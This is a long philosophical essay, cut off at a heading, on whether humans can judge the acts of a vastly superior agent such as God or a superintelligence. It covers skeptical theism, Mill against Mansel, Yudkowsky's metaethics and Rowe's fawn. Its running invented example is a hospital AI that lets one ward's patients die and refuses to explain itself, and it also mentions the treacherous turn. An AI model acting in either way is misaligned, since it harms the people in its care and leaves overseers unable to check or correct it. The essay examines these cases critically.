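# Whether humans can judge a vastly superior agent's actions as good or bad

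## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long disputed whether humans can judge the conduct of an agent vastly superior to themselves. In the philosophy of religion, the agent is God, and the dispute is about how an all-powerful and perfectly good creator could permit the suffering we see. Writers on artificial intelligence now face a similar question about superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some people hold that an act that would be wrong for a person is wrong for any agent, and that we may say so. Others think the agent's reasons may be so far beyond our understanding that our judgment is worth little. In this report, a superior agent is any agent, such as God or a superintelligence, that far exceeds humans in knowledge, reasoning or power, whether or not it is good.

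In an invented case, a country puts an AI system far more capable than any human doctor or administrator in charge of its hospitals, and for several years they do very well. Then the system withholds treatment from the patients of a single ward, while care everywhere else in the country continues as before. The drugs and equipment are available, and the staff can find nothing unusual about these patients, all of whom die. When the health minister demands an explanation, the system replies only that its reasons are too complex for a human to follow.

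May we call this wrong? The system might have unseen reasons, which are justifying reasons that a superior agent may have and humans cannot identify. The opening question combines several inferences, which we should distinguish before asking how seriously to take that possibility.

1. May we infer from a harmful-looking act that the act is bad? The patients died and treatment was at hand. That looks wrong, but the question is whether it was wrong once everything relevant is counted.
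2. May we infer from the act that the agent is bad? This is a question about what the system is aiming at, and about whether to leave it in charge.
3. May we infer from a kind-looking act that the agent is good? The hospitals did well for years, and most of them still do.

The answers can differ. If the system misread some test results and took the patients for carriers of a lethal infection, it did something terrible, although its goals may have been exactly what everyone hoped. If the infection was real and would have killed thousands, but the system cared only because an epidemic would have interrupted its electricity supply, many people would accept the act and still want the system out of the hospitals. The system's good years are consistent with both cases.

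### Friendly and unfriendly

The usual word for a well-disposed AI is "friendly". Yudkowsky (2001) capitalizes the word in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to build a benevolent AI, and applies it to AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Such a system is Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky chose the word to avoid presupposing a particular inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. In the glossary, he explains Friendliness intuitively as whatever a human would view as benevolent rather than malevolent.

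Yudkowsky does not strictly equate "friendly" with "what a human would view as benevolent". Taken strictly, that explanation would settle the hospital case too quickly, because an act whose benevolence no human could ever recognise would be unfriendly by definition. He imagines a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. We would be more inclined to trust its philosophy than theirs, though it would still match the plainer parts of friendliness, such as not killing off humanity. So human reactions settle those plainer parts, and the AI may correct us on the rest. A safer definition is that an AI is friendly if it has goals whose pursuit is good for humans and others who matter, and unfriendly if it lacks them. An unfriendly AI may therefore be indifferent rather than hostile.

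In the same work, Yudkowsky counts most scenarios in which an AI kills a human as unFriendly, but he allows for extenuating circumstances, as we do with people. His example is a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient at the patient's informed and explicit request. Unlike the hospital system's reply, this is an excuse anyone can follow. He also uses the term "failure of Friendliness" for a mistake, either in an AI's goals or in its beliefs about the world, that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly. Misreading the test results would be an example. Because such mistakes are possible, a single bad act, however bad, does not by itself prove that the agent is bad.

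### Superior in what respect?

Calling the system "far more capable than any human" could be a claim about its knowledge (which here includes its skill in reasoning), its power to bring things about, or its moral insight (its ability to see what is good and right and how much each consideration weighs). People easily shift from one of these meanings to another, and arguments about superior agents often depend on that shift in ways that go unnoticed.

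Knowledge and power do not always go together. A seismologist may know that a fault will slip but be unable to stop it, and a dictator can starve a province he knows nothing about. The same is true of vastly superior agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* considers a deity who knows everything and is morally perfect, but is too far from Earth to prevent the evils here.

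Almost any moral disagreement is partly about facts, which makes it more tempting to infer moral insight from knowledge. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer road deaths. A traffic controller that knew which side was safer could end the quarrel without any moral insight, but only because the factions already agreed on what the traffic system was for. Whether the patients in the ward carried an infection is also a factual question, and the system may well know the answer better than we do. But more data about infections will not by itself settle whether a hospital may let its patients die, without their consent, to protect other people.

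An agent that knows far more than we do may still not know the moral truths, if there are any, although it seems right that an agent that knew everything would know them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He points out that an agent could have that skill to perfection and still lack some faculty needed to fully comprehend objective moral facts.

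Moral insight also differs from goodness, since an agent might see what is right and have no wish to do it. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He adds some qualifications, such as that a very dim mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them, and philosophers dispute whether intelligence tends to make an agent good.

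### Results and constraints

Whether unseen reasons could excuse the hospital system also depends on what makes an act right. Some people think the right act is whichever has the best consequences. On this view, the system did right if the deaths in the ward brought about a large enough benefit elsewhere. Other people accept moral constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of acts, such as killing an innocent person, that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. For someone who accepts a constraint that covers the ward, the act could be wrong even if the hidden benefit is real.

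The same division appears in the dispute about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments based only on how good or bad states of affairs are from arguments based on the properties that make actions right or wrong. Its example is a world containing a billion units of natural suffering. If the suffering is spread evenly over trillions of people whose lives are otherwise ecstatically happy, hardly anyone will find it a serious problem. If all of it falls on one innocent person, whose life is extraordinary pain from beginning to end, almost everyone will. The total is the same in both cases, so a theory that considers only totals has to treat them alike. The example shows how much a verdict on a superior agent can depend on the moral theory behind it, even before considering reasons beyond our grasp. It does not prove that there are constraints, because one can judge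 actions by their results and still care about how those results are distributed.

The ward is a less clear case for constraints than an outright killing, because many people who accept a strict rule against killing accept a looser one against letting people die. But constraints apply more clearly to the system than they would to a passer-by, because it was responsible for these patients and had the means to treat them.

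A rule without exceptions can also be justified by its results. Yudkowsky uses the term "ethical injunction" for a rule never to do a certain thing, even when doing it seems justified, because the agent is then more likely to have made a mistake in reasoning than to have found a real justification. He thinks such rules mainly compensate for known biases, which he hopes are peculiar to humans. If he is right, a superior agent might need these rules less than we do. Lacking those biases would not exempt it from a moral constraint, because a moral constraint is not a precaution against error.

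### Terms from the problem of evil

Philosophers of religion use "evil" for anything seriously bad that happens, including disease and earthquakes as well as cruelty. They call an evil gratuitous if it is not needed for any greater good or to prevent an equal or worse harm. Rowe (1991), in *Ruminations about evil*, describes a gratuitous evil as one that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing an equal or worse harm. An evil is needed for a good only if the good could not be had without it. Neighbours may grow closer by rebuilding after a tornado, but if a block party would have brought them just as close, the tornado was not necessary for that good and the good cannot justify it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theodicies*).

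The evidential argument from evil holds that the harms we see make a perfectly good and all-powerful God improbable. The older, logical argument makes the stronger claim that God and evil cannot coexist at all. Rowe's version of the evidential argument, the best known, starts from evils that seem gratuitous.

A theodicy explains what would actually justify God in permitting evil. One example is the claim that people can develop courage and compassion only in a world with real hardship. In the hospital case, the counterpart would be a spokesman who explained what the deaths in the ward were for.

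Skeptical theism is the view that our failure to see God's reason for an evil is not good evidence that he has none. It does not suggest what the reason might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* builds the view from the claims that even if God exists we should doubt our ability to predict his plans, and that this doubt undermines or greatly weakens arguments from evil. Despite the name, an atheist can accept both claims. In the hospital, the skeptical theist's counterpart would have no idea why the patients died, and would tell us that our not knowing either is very weak evidence that there was no good reason.

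### How God and a superintelligence differ

The legal scholar Danaher (2015) argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that the debates about God and about AI share a pattern. In each, one side infers how an event really is from how it seems, and the other rejects the inference because our minds are limited. He notes that skeptical theists reject the inference from what seems evil to what is evil, while Bostrom rejects the inference from what seems benign to what is benign. Bostrom's reason is what he calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong. Danaher thinks the debates are alike despite this and the other differences he lists. He may be right, but several differences between God and an AI change what an argument can prove.

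One of them is power. Theists traditionally take God to be omnipotent, so he needs a harm only if the good in question is logically impossible without it. A superintelligence has finite time and materials. *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (Barta, 2023), an unpublished draft, contrasts God's unlimited power, knowledge and goodness with a physical mind that is only as powerful, knowledgeable and good as physics permits. It also argues that these three traits probably compete, so that perfecting one means giving up some of another, but this rests largely on treating such trade-offs as the default until someone rules them out. A limited agent can therefore have an excuse that God could not have, that it had no better way. The excuse fails if the agent could in fact have done better. A lesser deity who knew of a particular evil and could have stepped in would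 face much the same argument about that evil as an omnipotent one. The hospital system can't use the excuse either, because it had the drugs in the cupboard.

God and a superintelligence also relate to goodness differently. The classical conception defines God as perfectly good, partly because believers are looking for a being who deserves worship. If even one evil is truly gratuitous, the conclusion is that no such God exists, not that God exists and is wicked. The hospital system exists whatever we decide about the ward, so we judge its character instead. The definition also gives the theist an advantage. Someone with independent grounds for believing in a perfectly good God can infer that God has a justifying reason for allowing an evil, even if we can't see it. We can't infer this about the hospital system without first showing that it is friendly, which is one of the things in dispute.

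Finally, God is the creator of the world, while a superintelligence is a creature in it. Danaher argues that if God made and sustains everything, then everything we observe tells us something about his intentions, and it would be strange to call all of it uninformative. An AI has made very little of what we see, so we have only its own conduct to go on, perhaps observed under artificial test conditions. Danaher concludes that deep skepticism is easier to defend about a superintelligence than about God. But a superintelligence also has makers, and Bostrom remarks that if they succeed in giving it a stable goal of their choosing, anyone who knows the goal can predict that the system will pursue it. Nobody has that kind of access to God. The prediction depends on the designers having succeeded, though, and after the deaths in the ward the minister would have good reason to ask them how sure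 they are.

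## Whether "good" means the same when said of a superior being

Suppose an engineer assures the health minister that the hospital system is good despite the deaths in the ward, but adds that "good" means something different for such a mind than for a doctor. The minister could fairly ask what his assurance means. Two British philosophers argued over a similar assurance about God in the mid-nineteenth century. We should consider their dispute before the one about unseen reasons, because we can't tell what a hidden reason would have to justify until we know what we mean by calling a superior agent good.

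### Mansel on divine goodness

In *Lecture VII* of *The Limits of Religious Thought Examined in Eight Lectures*, given in 1858, the Oxford philosopher and clergyman Henry Longueville Mansel argues against Kant. Kant held that the human mind shapes everything we know, so that we know things only as they appear to us. But he made an exception for morality, holding that the moral law binds every rational being, including God. Mansel thinks this exception is unjustified because we can imagine other minds only by assuming that they resemble ours, so a supposed law for all possible minds is really a law for human minds.

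Mansel accepts that God is good. He believes in an absolute morality, identical with God's eternal nature, and denies only that we can work out what it is. He argues that human morality comes to us as a law, which implies that someone has authority over us and that we might disobey. But no one has authority over God, and God cannot disobey. He concludes that human morality is not the same as God's and is not "adequate to measure" it.

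Mansel also argues, more modestly, that if our duties depend on how humans live, God could suspend one of them without violating the eternal principle behind it. The commandment against killing, for example, presupposes that people can die, the one against adultery that they marry, and the one against theft that they own things. He reasons similarly that we ought to forgive each other because we are weak, need forgiveness ourselves and exaggerate our injuries. Since none of this applies to God, we can't infer that God ought to forgive us.

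*Lecture VII* adds that our moral sense is too pliable to test religious doctrines. Critics objected that it was unjust for Christ to suffer in place of the guilty. Mansel replies that if the Bible had instead promised free pardon to anyone who repents, they would have complained that this made light of sin, and if it had promised strict rewards and punishments, they would have called God unlovable. He infers that a test which can condemn every scheme deserves little confidence when it condemns one. But this shows only that someone can object to each scheme, and some of the objections may be much better than others. Every system of criminal punishment has critics too, and we can still tell the worse systems from the better ones.

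Mansel then grants that some doctrines and practices carry convincing proof that God cannot have revealed or commanded them, which seems to undercut his stronger claim. If that is true, we can use human morality to judge something about God, at least by ruling out the worst doctrines and practices.

### Mill's reply

Sir William Hamilton, a professor at Edinburgh, held that all human knowledge is relative. Grote's *Review of the Work of Mr John Stuart Mill* (1868) explains that Hamilton usually meant relative to the mind that knows. Hamilton's disciple Mansel applied this doctrine to God. John Stuart Mill replied in 1865, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*, with an argument that has roughly four premises.

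1. Words such as "good", "just" and "merciful" mean what they mean when we apply them to people.
2. If God's goodness is a different quality from human goodness, and not simply more of it, then "good" has a new meaning when we apply it to God.
3. Infinity does not by itself turn goodness into a different quality. An infinite thing has all the properties of a finite thing of the same kind, except those that depend on being finite.
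4. We have reason to praise or trust a being for some quality only if we know that the quality deserves it.

Mill argued that we have no reason to praise God's goodness unless it is the goodness we admire in people, in a far greater degree. He thought it dishonest to call God "good" without using the word in its ordinary sense, and he wrote that he would rather go to hell than call a being good who was not good in that sense.

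Mansel largely shares the first premise, since he too says that we can conceive moral qualities only as we know them in ourselves. But the examples from which we learned a word do not determine everything it applies to. People learned the word "star" from points of light in the night sky, and the Sun turned out to be a star. "Good" might likewise apply to beings very unlike us and to acts that surprise us. The premise still holds if it means only that "good" must refer to whatever made us call people good in the first place.

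The second premise is hard to deny, but it does not count against everything Mansel says. A rule can suit human circumstances and still express a principle that holds elsewhere. Concern for children's safety, for example, produces different rules beside a river and in a desert. Mansel also says that the lowest and highest human conceptions of duty differ only in degree, which leaves room for conceptions higher than ours. Mill could accept all this. The premise does count against Mansel's claim that no human conception can capture absolute morality at all. If that were true, nothing except his concession would prevent absolute morality from including what we call cruelty.

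Mansel also argues against the third premise by comparing morality with number and magnitude, which he thinks give us certain knowledge within human limits but lead to contradictions when we try to conceive them as infinite. Mathematicians have since learned to reason consistently about infinite collections, but these do behave differently from finite ones. We can pair all the whole numbers one-to-one with the even numbers alone, although no finite collection can be paired this way with only part of itself. Mill's exception covers this case, but to apply it to goodness, we need to know which features of goodness depend on being finite. Courage probably does, because an agent that nothing can harm has nothing to be brave about. It is much less clear why a willingness to relieve suffering would, and anyone who thinks it does needs to explain why.

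The fourth premise is compatible with trusting things we don't understand. A patient can rely on a drug her doctor calls effective without knowing how it works, because she knows that "effective" means it will probably make her better. If the doctor used the word in some sense unknown to her, his assurance would be worthless. A believer might worship God out of awe at his greatness, without moral approval, though people also feel awe at volcanoes. Mill also asks why we should believe what God tells us. Believers who accept a revelation assume that its author is truthful in the ordinary sense. If God's truthfulness might be something else altogether, he can't reassure us by saying that he is truthful. This may be the most damaging part of the reply, since Mansel wants us to rely on faith where reason stops.

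Mill's argument shows only that "good" must keep its usual implications when said of a superior being. If someone calls the hospital system good, the deaths could count against that claim. The argument does not show that a good God would act as we expect, because someone can mean exactly what Mill means by "good" and still believe that God knows of consequences we have missed.

### Aquinas and analogy

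In the *Summa Theologiae*, written in the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argues that we apply "good" to God and to creatures analogically. A word used analogically has meanings that are related but not identical. For example, we call an animal healthy, and we call a medicine healthy because it causes health in the animal. The meanings of "bank" for rivers and money, by contrast, are unrelated. Aquinas thinks that goodness exists first and most fully in God, and that creatures have an imperfect likeness of it. Calling God good therefore means more to him than that God causes good things, since God also causes bodies and we do not call him a body. The word is true of God, although we understand it through creatures, in a way that does not fit him.

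Whether this leaves enough shared meaning for a human verdict to count depends on which inferences the word still supports. If yoghurt is healthy, we can infer that eating it tends to keep people well, but not that it has a steady pulse, as we might infer about a healthy person. John Duns Scotus, who wrote a generation after Aquinas, objected that unless a word has some common meaning in both uses, every argument from creatures to God rests on an ambiguity. For example, we can argue that God does not torment children for amusement because God is good and no good agent does that, but the argument is valid only if "good", when said of God, keeps at least the part of its meaning that excludes such torment.

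A follower of Aquinas may argue that if God's goodness is fuller than ours, whatever is flatly contrary to goodness in us is also contrary to it in God. That gives human verdicts some basis. It is less clear whether the analogy supports further inferences, such as that a good God relieves suffering when he easily can. With ordinary analogies, we find out by examining both things. We call a sheepdog loyal, and by watching it we learn that its loyalty includes staying with the flock but not keeping secrets. Nobody can examine God's goodness in this way, so the theory of analogy alone supports little beyond that minimum. A believer who stresses the difference in meaning whenever a verdict goes against God, but ignores it when praising him, has in practice returned to Mansel's position.

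### Good without duties

Some recent philosophers avoid the problem by denying that God's goodness is moral goodness. Brian Davies, a Dominican who follows Aquinas, argues in *The Reality of God and the Problem of Evil* (2006) that God is not a moral agent, and is neither well behaved nor badly behaved. In his view, duties belong to agents who live among others, and God, as the cause of there being anything at all, is not one agent among others. Davies thinks God is good because he is the source of everything that creatures find desirable. If Davies is right, both those who condemn God for permitting evil and those who defend him by offering excuses have misunderstood what he is.

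In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Mark Murphy argues that God acts for reasons but is not required to promote the welfare of creatures. God has reasons that would make promoting it rational, much as a person may have good reasons to learn the cello yet do nothing wrong by not learning it. Murphy thinks that God must not intend evil, but that any policy God has of caring for creatures is one he freely adopted. On this view, the evils we see are much weaker evidence against the existence of an absolutely perfect being than most philosophers suppose.

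Mill could not accuse either writer of exploiting the old meaning of "good", since both say that they have dropped part of it. The omission becomes a problem when someone wants to rely on God. If God is good in Davies's sense, the parents of a sick child cannot infer from this whether God will help. Murphy's God may have committed himself to caring for people, but then we rely on the commitment and not on his perfection, and we need evidence that he made it and will keep it. Perhaps deceiving us would count as intending an evil, in which case Murphy's view would rule out a false promise, but we would still need evidence that God made a promise. Praise is less of a problem, because we can admire a perfect being and may have more to thank him for if he did not have to help us.

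God's exemption does not extend to a superintelligence. Davies bases it on God being the source of everything, and Murphy bases it on God's absolute perfection. Neither reason applies to the hospital system, which people made and gave patients to look after.

### From the Euthyphro dilemma to the stone tablet

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A later version of the question replaces the gods with God and piety with goodness. If an act is good because God commands it, cruelty would be good if he commanded it, and "God's commands are good" means only that they are his commands. If God commands an act because it is good, its goodness does not come from the command, and we could in principle judge God by the same standard.

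Many theists reply that the standard is God's own nature. Mansel, for example, says that God did not create absolute morality, which is as eternal as God himself. We can then ask whether cruelty would have been good if God's nature had been cruel. The theist will probably answer that his nature could not have been cruel. But we can recognise this as good news only if we have some grasp of what is wrong with cruelty, apart from knowing that God's nature excludes it.

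Yudkowsky puts the same problem to people who believe in an objective morality without a God. *The Moral Void* (2008) opens by asking whether you would kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do, a question he once suggested for job interviews on a friendly AI project. He then imagines that morality is part of the structure of the universe, as if written on a stone tablet, and that we finally read the tablet and find the words "Pain Is Good". He asks what we would have hoped to find there, and why we shouldn't simply act on that.

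One reader of *The Moral Void* commented that he would follow the tablet and conclude that his intuition about pain was mistaken. He argued that if we may overrule an objective morality because we dislike it, so may a psychopath. His answer is reasonable if the tablet states moral truths, but the example gives us no reason to think it does. Being old or part of the universe does not make an inscription true, just as coming from someone powerful does not make a command good.

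The same essay describes an experiment on how authority affects moral judgment. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren, aged 8 to 14, the biblical story in which Joshua's army kills every man, woman and child in Jericho. Asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly, 66% of the children approved and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children read a matching story about a General Lin in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago. Only 7% of them approved, and 75% completely disapproved. Yudkowsky takes the result to show that the word "God" can switch off a person's morality. That may be right, but the second story also changed the nation, so loyalty to a familiar people could explain part of the gap. Some children may also have assumed that God had a good reason for wanting the city destroyed. They would then have been applying their usual standard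 to a different supposed fact, whereas a child who thought God's order made the slaughter good would have been using a different standard. We can't tell from the percentages how many children reasoned in each way.

### Could a morality lie wholly beyond us?

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he believed he knew nothing about morality. He thought it might even require exterminating the human species, and he expected a superintelligence to find the answer. He later decided that this position made no sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson had observed that someone who believes beavers are pure white, weigh 300 pounds and live in deserts has no beliefs about beavers at all, because we need to be right about some things before we can be wrong about the rest. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about morality, including how anyone might discover it, has given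 the word no meaning. Such a person also couldn't build a machine to find the answer, since they would have no reason to think one procedure likelier than another to produce it.

Yudkowsky then asks whether there could be a morality that humans neither perceive nor want to perceive, with no argument that would appeal to them, either for it or for a method that would lead them to it. He asks how it would differ from a tablet that read "Thou shalt murder" and gave no justification. His condition is extreme, and it does not exclude a moral truth that nobody has yet thought of, or one that we would accept only after years of argument.

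A commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* objected that this confuses being unknowable with being arbitrary. A truth can be hidden from us without being arbitrary, and our evolved intuitions might be as arbitrary as the tablet. The commenter is right that our ignorance does not make something false, but Yudkowsky's better point is about what the word "good" refers to. People could talk about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O because they drank it and washed in it. A realist, who thinks moral truths do not depend on what anyone believes about them, can say that "good" works in the same way. The real nature of goodness might surprise us, but it must have something to do with the cases from which we learned the word, or we would have discovered something else.

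### A standard that applies to everyone

Yudkowsky's account ties morality to human minds without making it a matter of opinion. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), three people come upon an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking everyone's ideas of fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky says a third each is fair, whatever Zaire thinks. If "fair" meant whatever everyone calls fair, the definition would be circular and give the word no content.

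In more complicated cases, he thinks, people may disagree about what is fair because one of them has reasoned badly from principles they share, or is wrong about the facts, perhaps thinking there are two pies. Or they may mean different things by "fair", in which case they want different outcomes but aren't disagreeing about any one thing.

*By Which It May Be Judged* then argues that rightness is a logical standard, not a physical object. We can't imagine making it right to slaughter babies by changing God's mind, rewriting a tablet or rearranging anything else in the world. Yudkowsky compares this with arithmetic. If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product of the two numbers is six, but that six isn't an object on the table. Similarly, we judge the universe by a standard that is not one of the things in it. On this view, we can judge the conduct of a God or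 a superintelligence by the same standard, and neither can change the standard by being powerful.

*The Meaning of Right* (2008) argues that "right" refers to an enormous computation that takes into account whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody could write down in full. The computation includes the moral arguments that would sway us if we heard them, so our present opinions only approximate it. On this account, if someone gave you a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" would still refer to the same standard whatever you wanted after taking the pill.

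The account has two weak points. First, humans may not share a single standard, and Yudkowsky says only that they have good reason to hope for a great deal of overlap. Second, a critic may ask why this standard matters more than the one in some other creature's mind. Yudkowsky answers that words like "justified" and "better" already refer to our standard, and by that standard it is better to save lives than to make paperclips. A machine that only wants paperclips would not deny this, but it would not care, and he thinks no argument could persuade every possible mind. Some will find this circular, and he admits that it is. He adds that we can't criticise our moral beliefs without relying on beliefs we already hold, but we can still reject some of them on the strength of others. He imagines a man who says that interracial marriage must be wrong because it disgusts him, and replies that a marriage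 between consenting people hurts nobody and that no general rule requires us to obey our intuitions.

### The baby-eating aliens

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* illustrates how humans and another species could mean different things by "good". Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes the story's crystalline, insect-like aliens, who eat their own children, though the children are sentient and suffer. The aliens endorse the practice on reflection, and they kept it even when they were able to change. The human word "good" translates into their language as "to eat children".

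If the aliens had believed that their children felt nothing, we could have shown them the evidence. If they had condemned all needless suffering but failed to notice that this included their children's, we could have pointed out the inconsistency. They make neither mistake, so on Yudkowsky's view they need not be wrong about goodness. They are talking about something else, which we have mistranslated as "good".

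R. M. Hare makes a well-known argument for the opposite view in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He imagines a missionary among cannibals whose general term of praise is applied to people who collect more scalps than average. Hare thinks the missionary should translate the term as "good". It is evaluative because the cannibals use it to commend people and guide choices, and they and the missionary really do disagree about whom to commend. On this view, the alien word might be a moral word after all.

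We can judge aliens who approve of eating children without settling what gives "good" its meaning. If the word takes its meaning from what we apply it to, the aliens aren't talking about goodness, so their approval doesn't show that the practice is good. If it takes its meaning from its use in praise and choice, they disagree with us, but their disagreement is no evidence that they are right. The same goes for a superior agent that calls its own conduct "good". We have to find out what it uses the word for before we can treat its opinion as bearing on ours.

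### What past moral blindness shows

Many realists would say that this ties morality too closely to the human mind. People failed for thousands of years to see what was wrong with slavery, and our generation is unlikely to be the first to see everything. There may be moral truths no human has yet grasped, and a better mind might find them first.

Moral change alone is weak evidence for this. Even if values merely drifted, each generation would see progress, because it would judge the past by its own opinions. The realist needs evidence that people changed their minds for good reasons, and the rejection of slavery provides some. Slavery's defenders relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and demanded protections for themselves that they denied to those people. Someone could see both faults without first adopting the values of a later century.

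The example therefore supports the realist's claim that we are probably wrong about some things now, perhaps badly. It gives much less support to the idea that morality could be alien to us. The arguments against slavery used standards that people already applied to themselves and their families, and enslaved people did not need a new concept of harm to know they were being wronged. Our descendants may condemn how we treat farm animals, and many people today would find the full consequences of that verdict shocking. But that verdict could follow from the familiar belief that suffering is bad and a better understanding of what animals feel.

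Realists also have to explain how anyone learns these truths. Carlsmith describes a version of realism on which moral facts lie outside nature and have no influence on it. We would then have no reason to think our intuitions match those facts, and would be no better placed to know them than a machine that values paperclips. On another version, reason somehow gives us access to moral facts. Carlsmith thinks realists of this kind should expect aliens and AIs to agree with us about morality once all of us are smart enough, just as we expect them to agree about mathematics. A more cautious realist may say that aliens and AIs would know the moral truth but might not care about it. In practice that comes close to Yudkowsky's position and to the orthogonality thesis.

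How much weight a superior agent's disagreement deserves depends heavily on which of these versions is right. If good reasoning tends to lead to moral truth, we have some reason to doubt ourselves when a much better reasoner disagrees with us after careful thought, though how much we should rely on its opinion is a separate question. If reasoning gives no access to moral truth, the agent's intelligence gives its moral opinions no extra weight.

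### Unfamiliar conclusions and replaced standards

Suppose the hospital system had finally shown that the available drugs would have left the patients in that ward paralysed and in constant agony while they appeared to be sleeping peacefully, which no doctor had suspected. People might still think that the system should have told someone, but the explanation appeals to something that everyone already cares about. Now suppose it had shown instead that the deaths completed a numerical pattern in the national statistics, and had added that such patterns matter more than lives. We could understand this explanation, but it would not justify the deaths by any standard we share, and the system would have to give us a reason to adopt a new one.

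When a superior agent reaches an unfamiliar conclusion, we can ask whether better information and reasoning would lead there from things we already accept, though the steps may be too many for a human to follow. Yudkowsky's phrase about arguments that would sway us is too imprecise to capture this, because a sufficiently clever speaker might sway us with tricks. He says in *The Meaning of Right* that our standard also determines what counts as an argument, which helps if that standard excludes tricks.

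Small changes to our moral beliefs might also add up to a complete replacement. A commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* compared moral thinking to repairing a ship while it is sailing, where we can replace any plank but not all of them at once. After enough repairs, none of the original planks may be left. Some replacements would still be better than others, and we need a reason for each one that draws on the beliefs we still hold. Being told that a wiser being prefers different values is not, by itself, such a reason.

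### What "AI's own ethics" could mean

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what an AI would need to have ethics of its own rather than rules from its designers. Lu suggests three abilities: to work out moral principles for itself as well as produce moral judgements, to intend to act on those principles, and to examine and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu defines these abilities by what they do, so an AI could have them without feelings or consciousness, but says present systems lack them.

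Lu compares two game-playing programs to show when we might credit a machine with such an ethics. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, guided by human-designed evaluations, and few people thought it had any insight into chess. AlphaGo later found new strategies in Go, and professional players began to study them. Lu argues that, similarly, the best explanation of an AI's moral conduct might one day be that it has a moral outlook of its own. But players can recognise AlphaGo's strange moves as good because the rules of Go determine who has won, and we have no comparable test for whether a strange moral principle is an improvement.

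The word "moral" also appears in each of Lu's conditions. A machine could derive principles about paperclips, act on them resolutely and revise them whenever they conflicted, without forming a view about right and wrong in Yudkowsky's sense. "AI's own ethics" might therefore mean either an independent attempt to answer the moral questions that humans ask, or any system of values that has the role for an AI that morality has for humans. Only the first kind could show that we are wrong about what we mean by "good".

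Lu expects a superintelligence's ethics to differ from ours and perhaps become incomprehensible to us. Its goals might include spreading intelligence or stabilising the galaxy. A relativist, who thinks moral truth varies with background and culture, could acknowledge the disagreement. But Lu thinks relativists excuse people from other cultures because we can imagine having grown up among them, and nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. A realist would expect the superintelligence to find the moral facts before we do, and Lu fears this could lead people to rely on it too much.

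That expectation depends partly on Lu's definition of "superintelligence" as a system that outperforms every human at every relevant task, including moral reasoning. By this definition, a superintelligence reasons better than us about morality, and a machine that excels at everything else but disregards right and wrong is not a superintelligence. If the hospital system's makers tell the minister that it is superintelligent, she still has to ask whether they tested its moral reasoning or only its medicine, and by what standard they marked the answers.

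## The argument that a superior agent may have reasons we cannot see

Suppose the makers of the hospital system convince the minister that it is good in the same sense as a doctor. They could still tell her that it had an excellent reason for letting the patients die that no human could work out. This defence concerns only what we may infer from our failure to find such a reason, and it keeps the same meaning of "good". Philosophers of religion have studied that inference closely since 1979, when William Rowe published *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism*.

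### Rowe's fawn

In Rowe's example, lightning starts a fire in a distant forest. The fire traps a fawn and burns it horribly, and the fawn lies in agony for days before it dies. Rowe (2006) returns to the example in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* and notes that nobody credits fawns with free will, so we can't explain the suffering as the result of the fawn's own bad choices. The suffering also doesn't improve anyone's character if nobody ever hears of it.

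The philosopher William Alston criticises Rowe's argument but considers it one of the most careful versions available. *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition* (Alston 1991) sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Some cases of intense suffering are gratuitous.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering it could, unless doing so meant losing a greater good or allowing an equal or worse evil.
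3. Therefore, no all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Alston thinks the claim about what a good being would prevent needs some revising. God might, for instance, have a policy of letting nature take its course, even though he could have made a single exception for the fawn without losing the policy's benefits. But Alston is willing to widen the list of relevant goods to cover such cases, so the main dispute is over the opening premise, that some suffering is gratuitous. Rowe defends that premise with another short argument.

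- We can see no good that would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering.
- So there is probably no such good.

Stephen Wykstra, a well-known critic of Rowe, calls this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. The inference is that because we see no reason, there is none.

Rowe grants that some familiar good might be connected with the fawn's suffering in a way we don't notice, but claims that we have rational grounds, though not proof, for thinking otherwise. He adds that we have even stronger grounds for thinking that at least one of the many similar cases of suffering is gratuitous, and one is enough for his argument. But if our failure to see a reason is no evidence in a single case, more cases won't help, just as a million people who can't see any bacteria on a needle are no better evidence that it is clean than one person is.

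### When not seeing something is evidence

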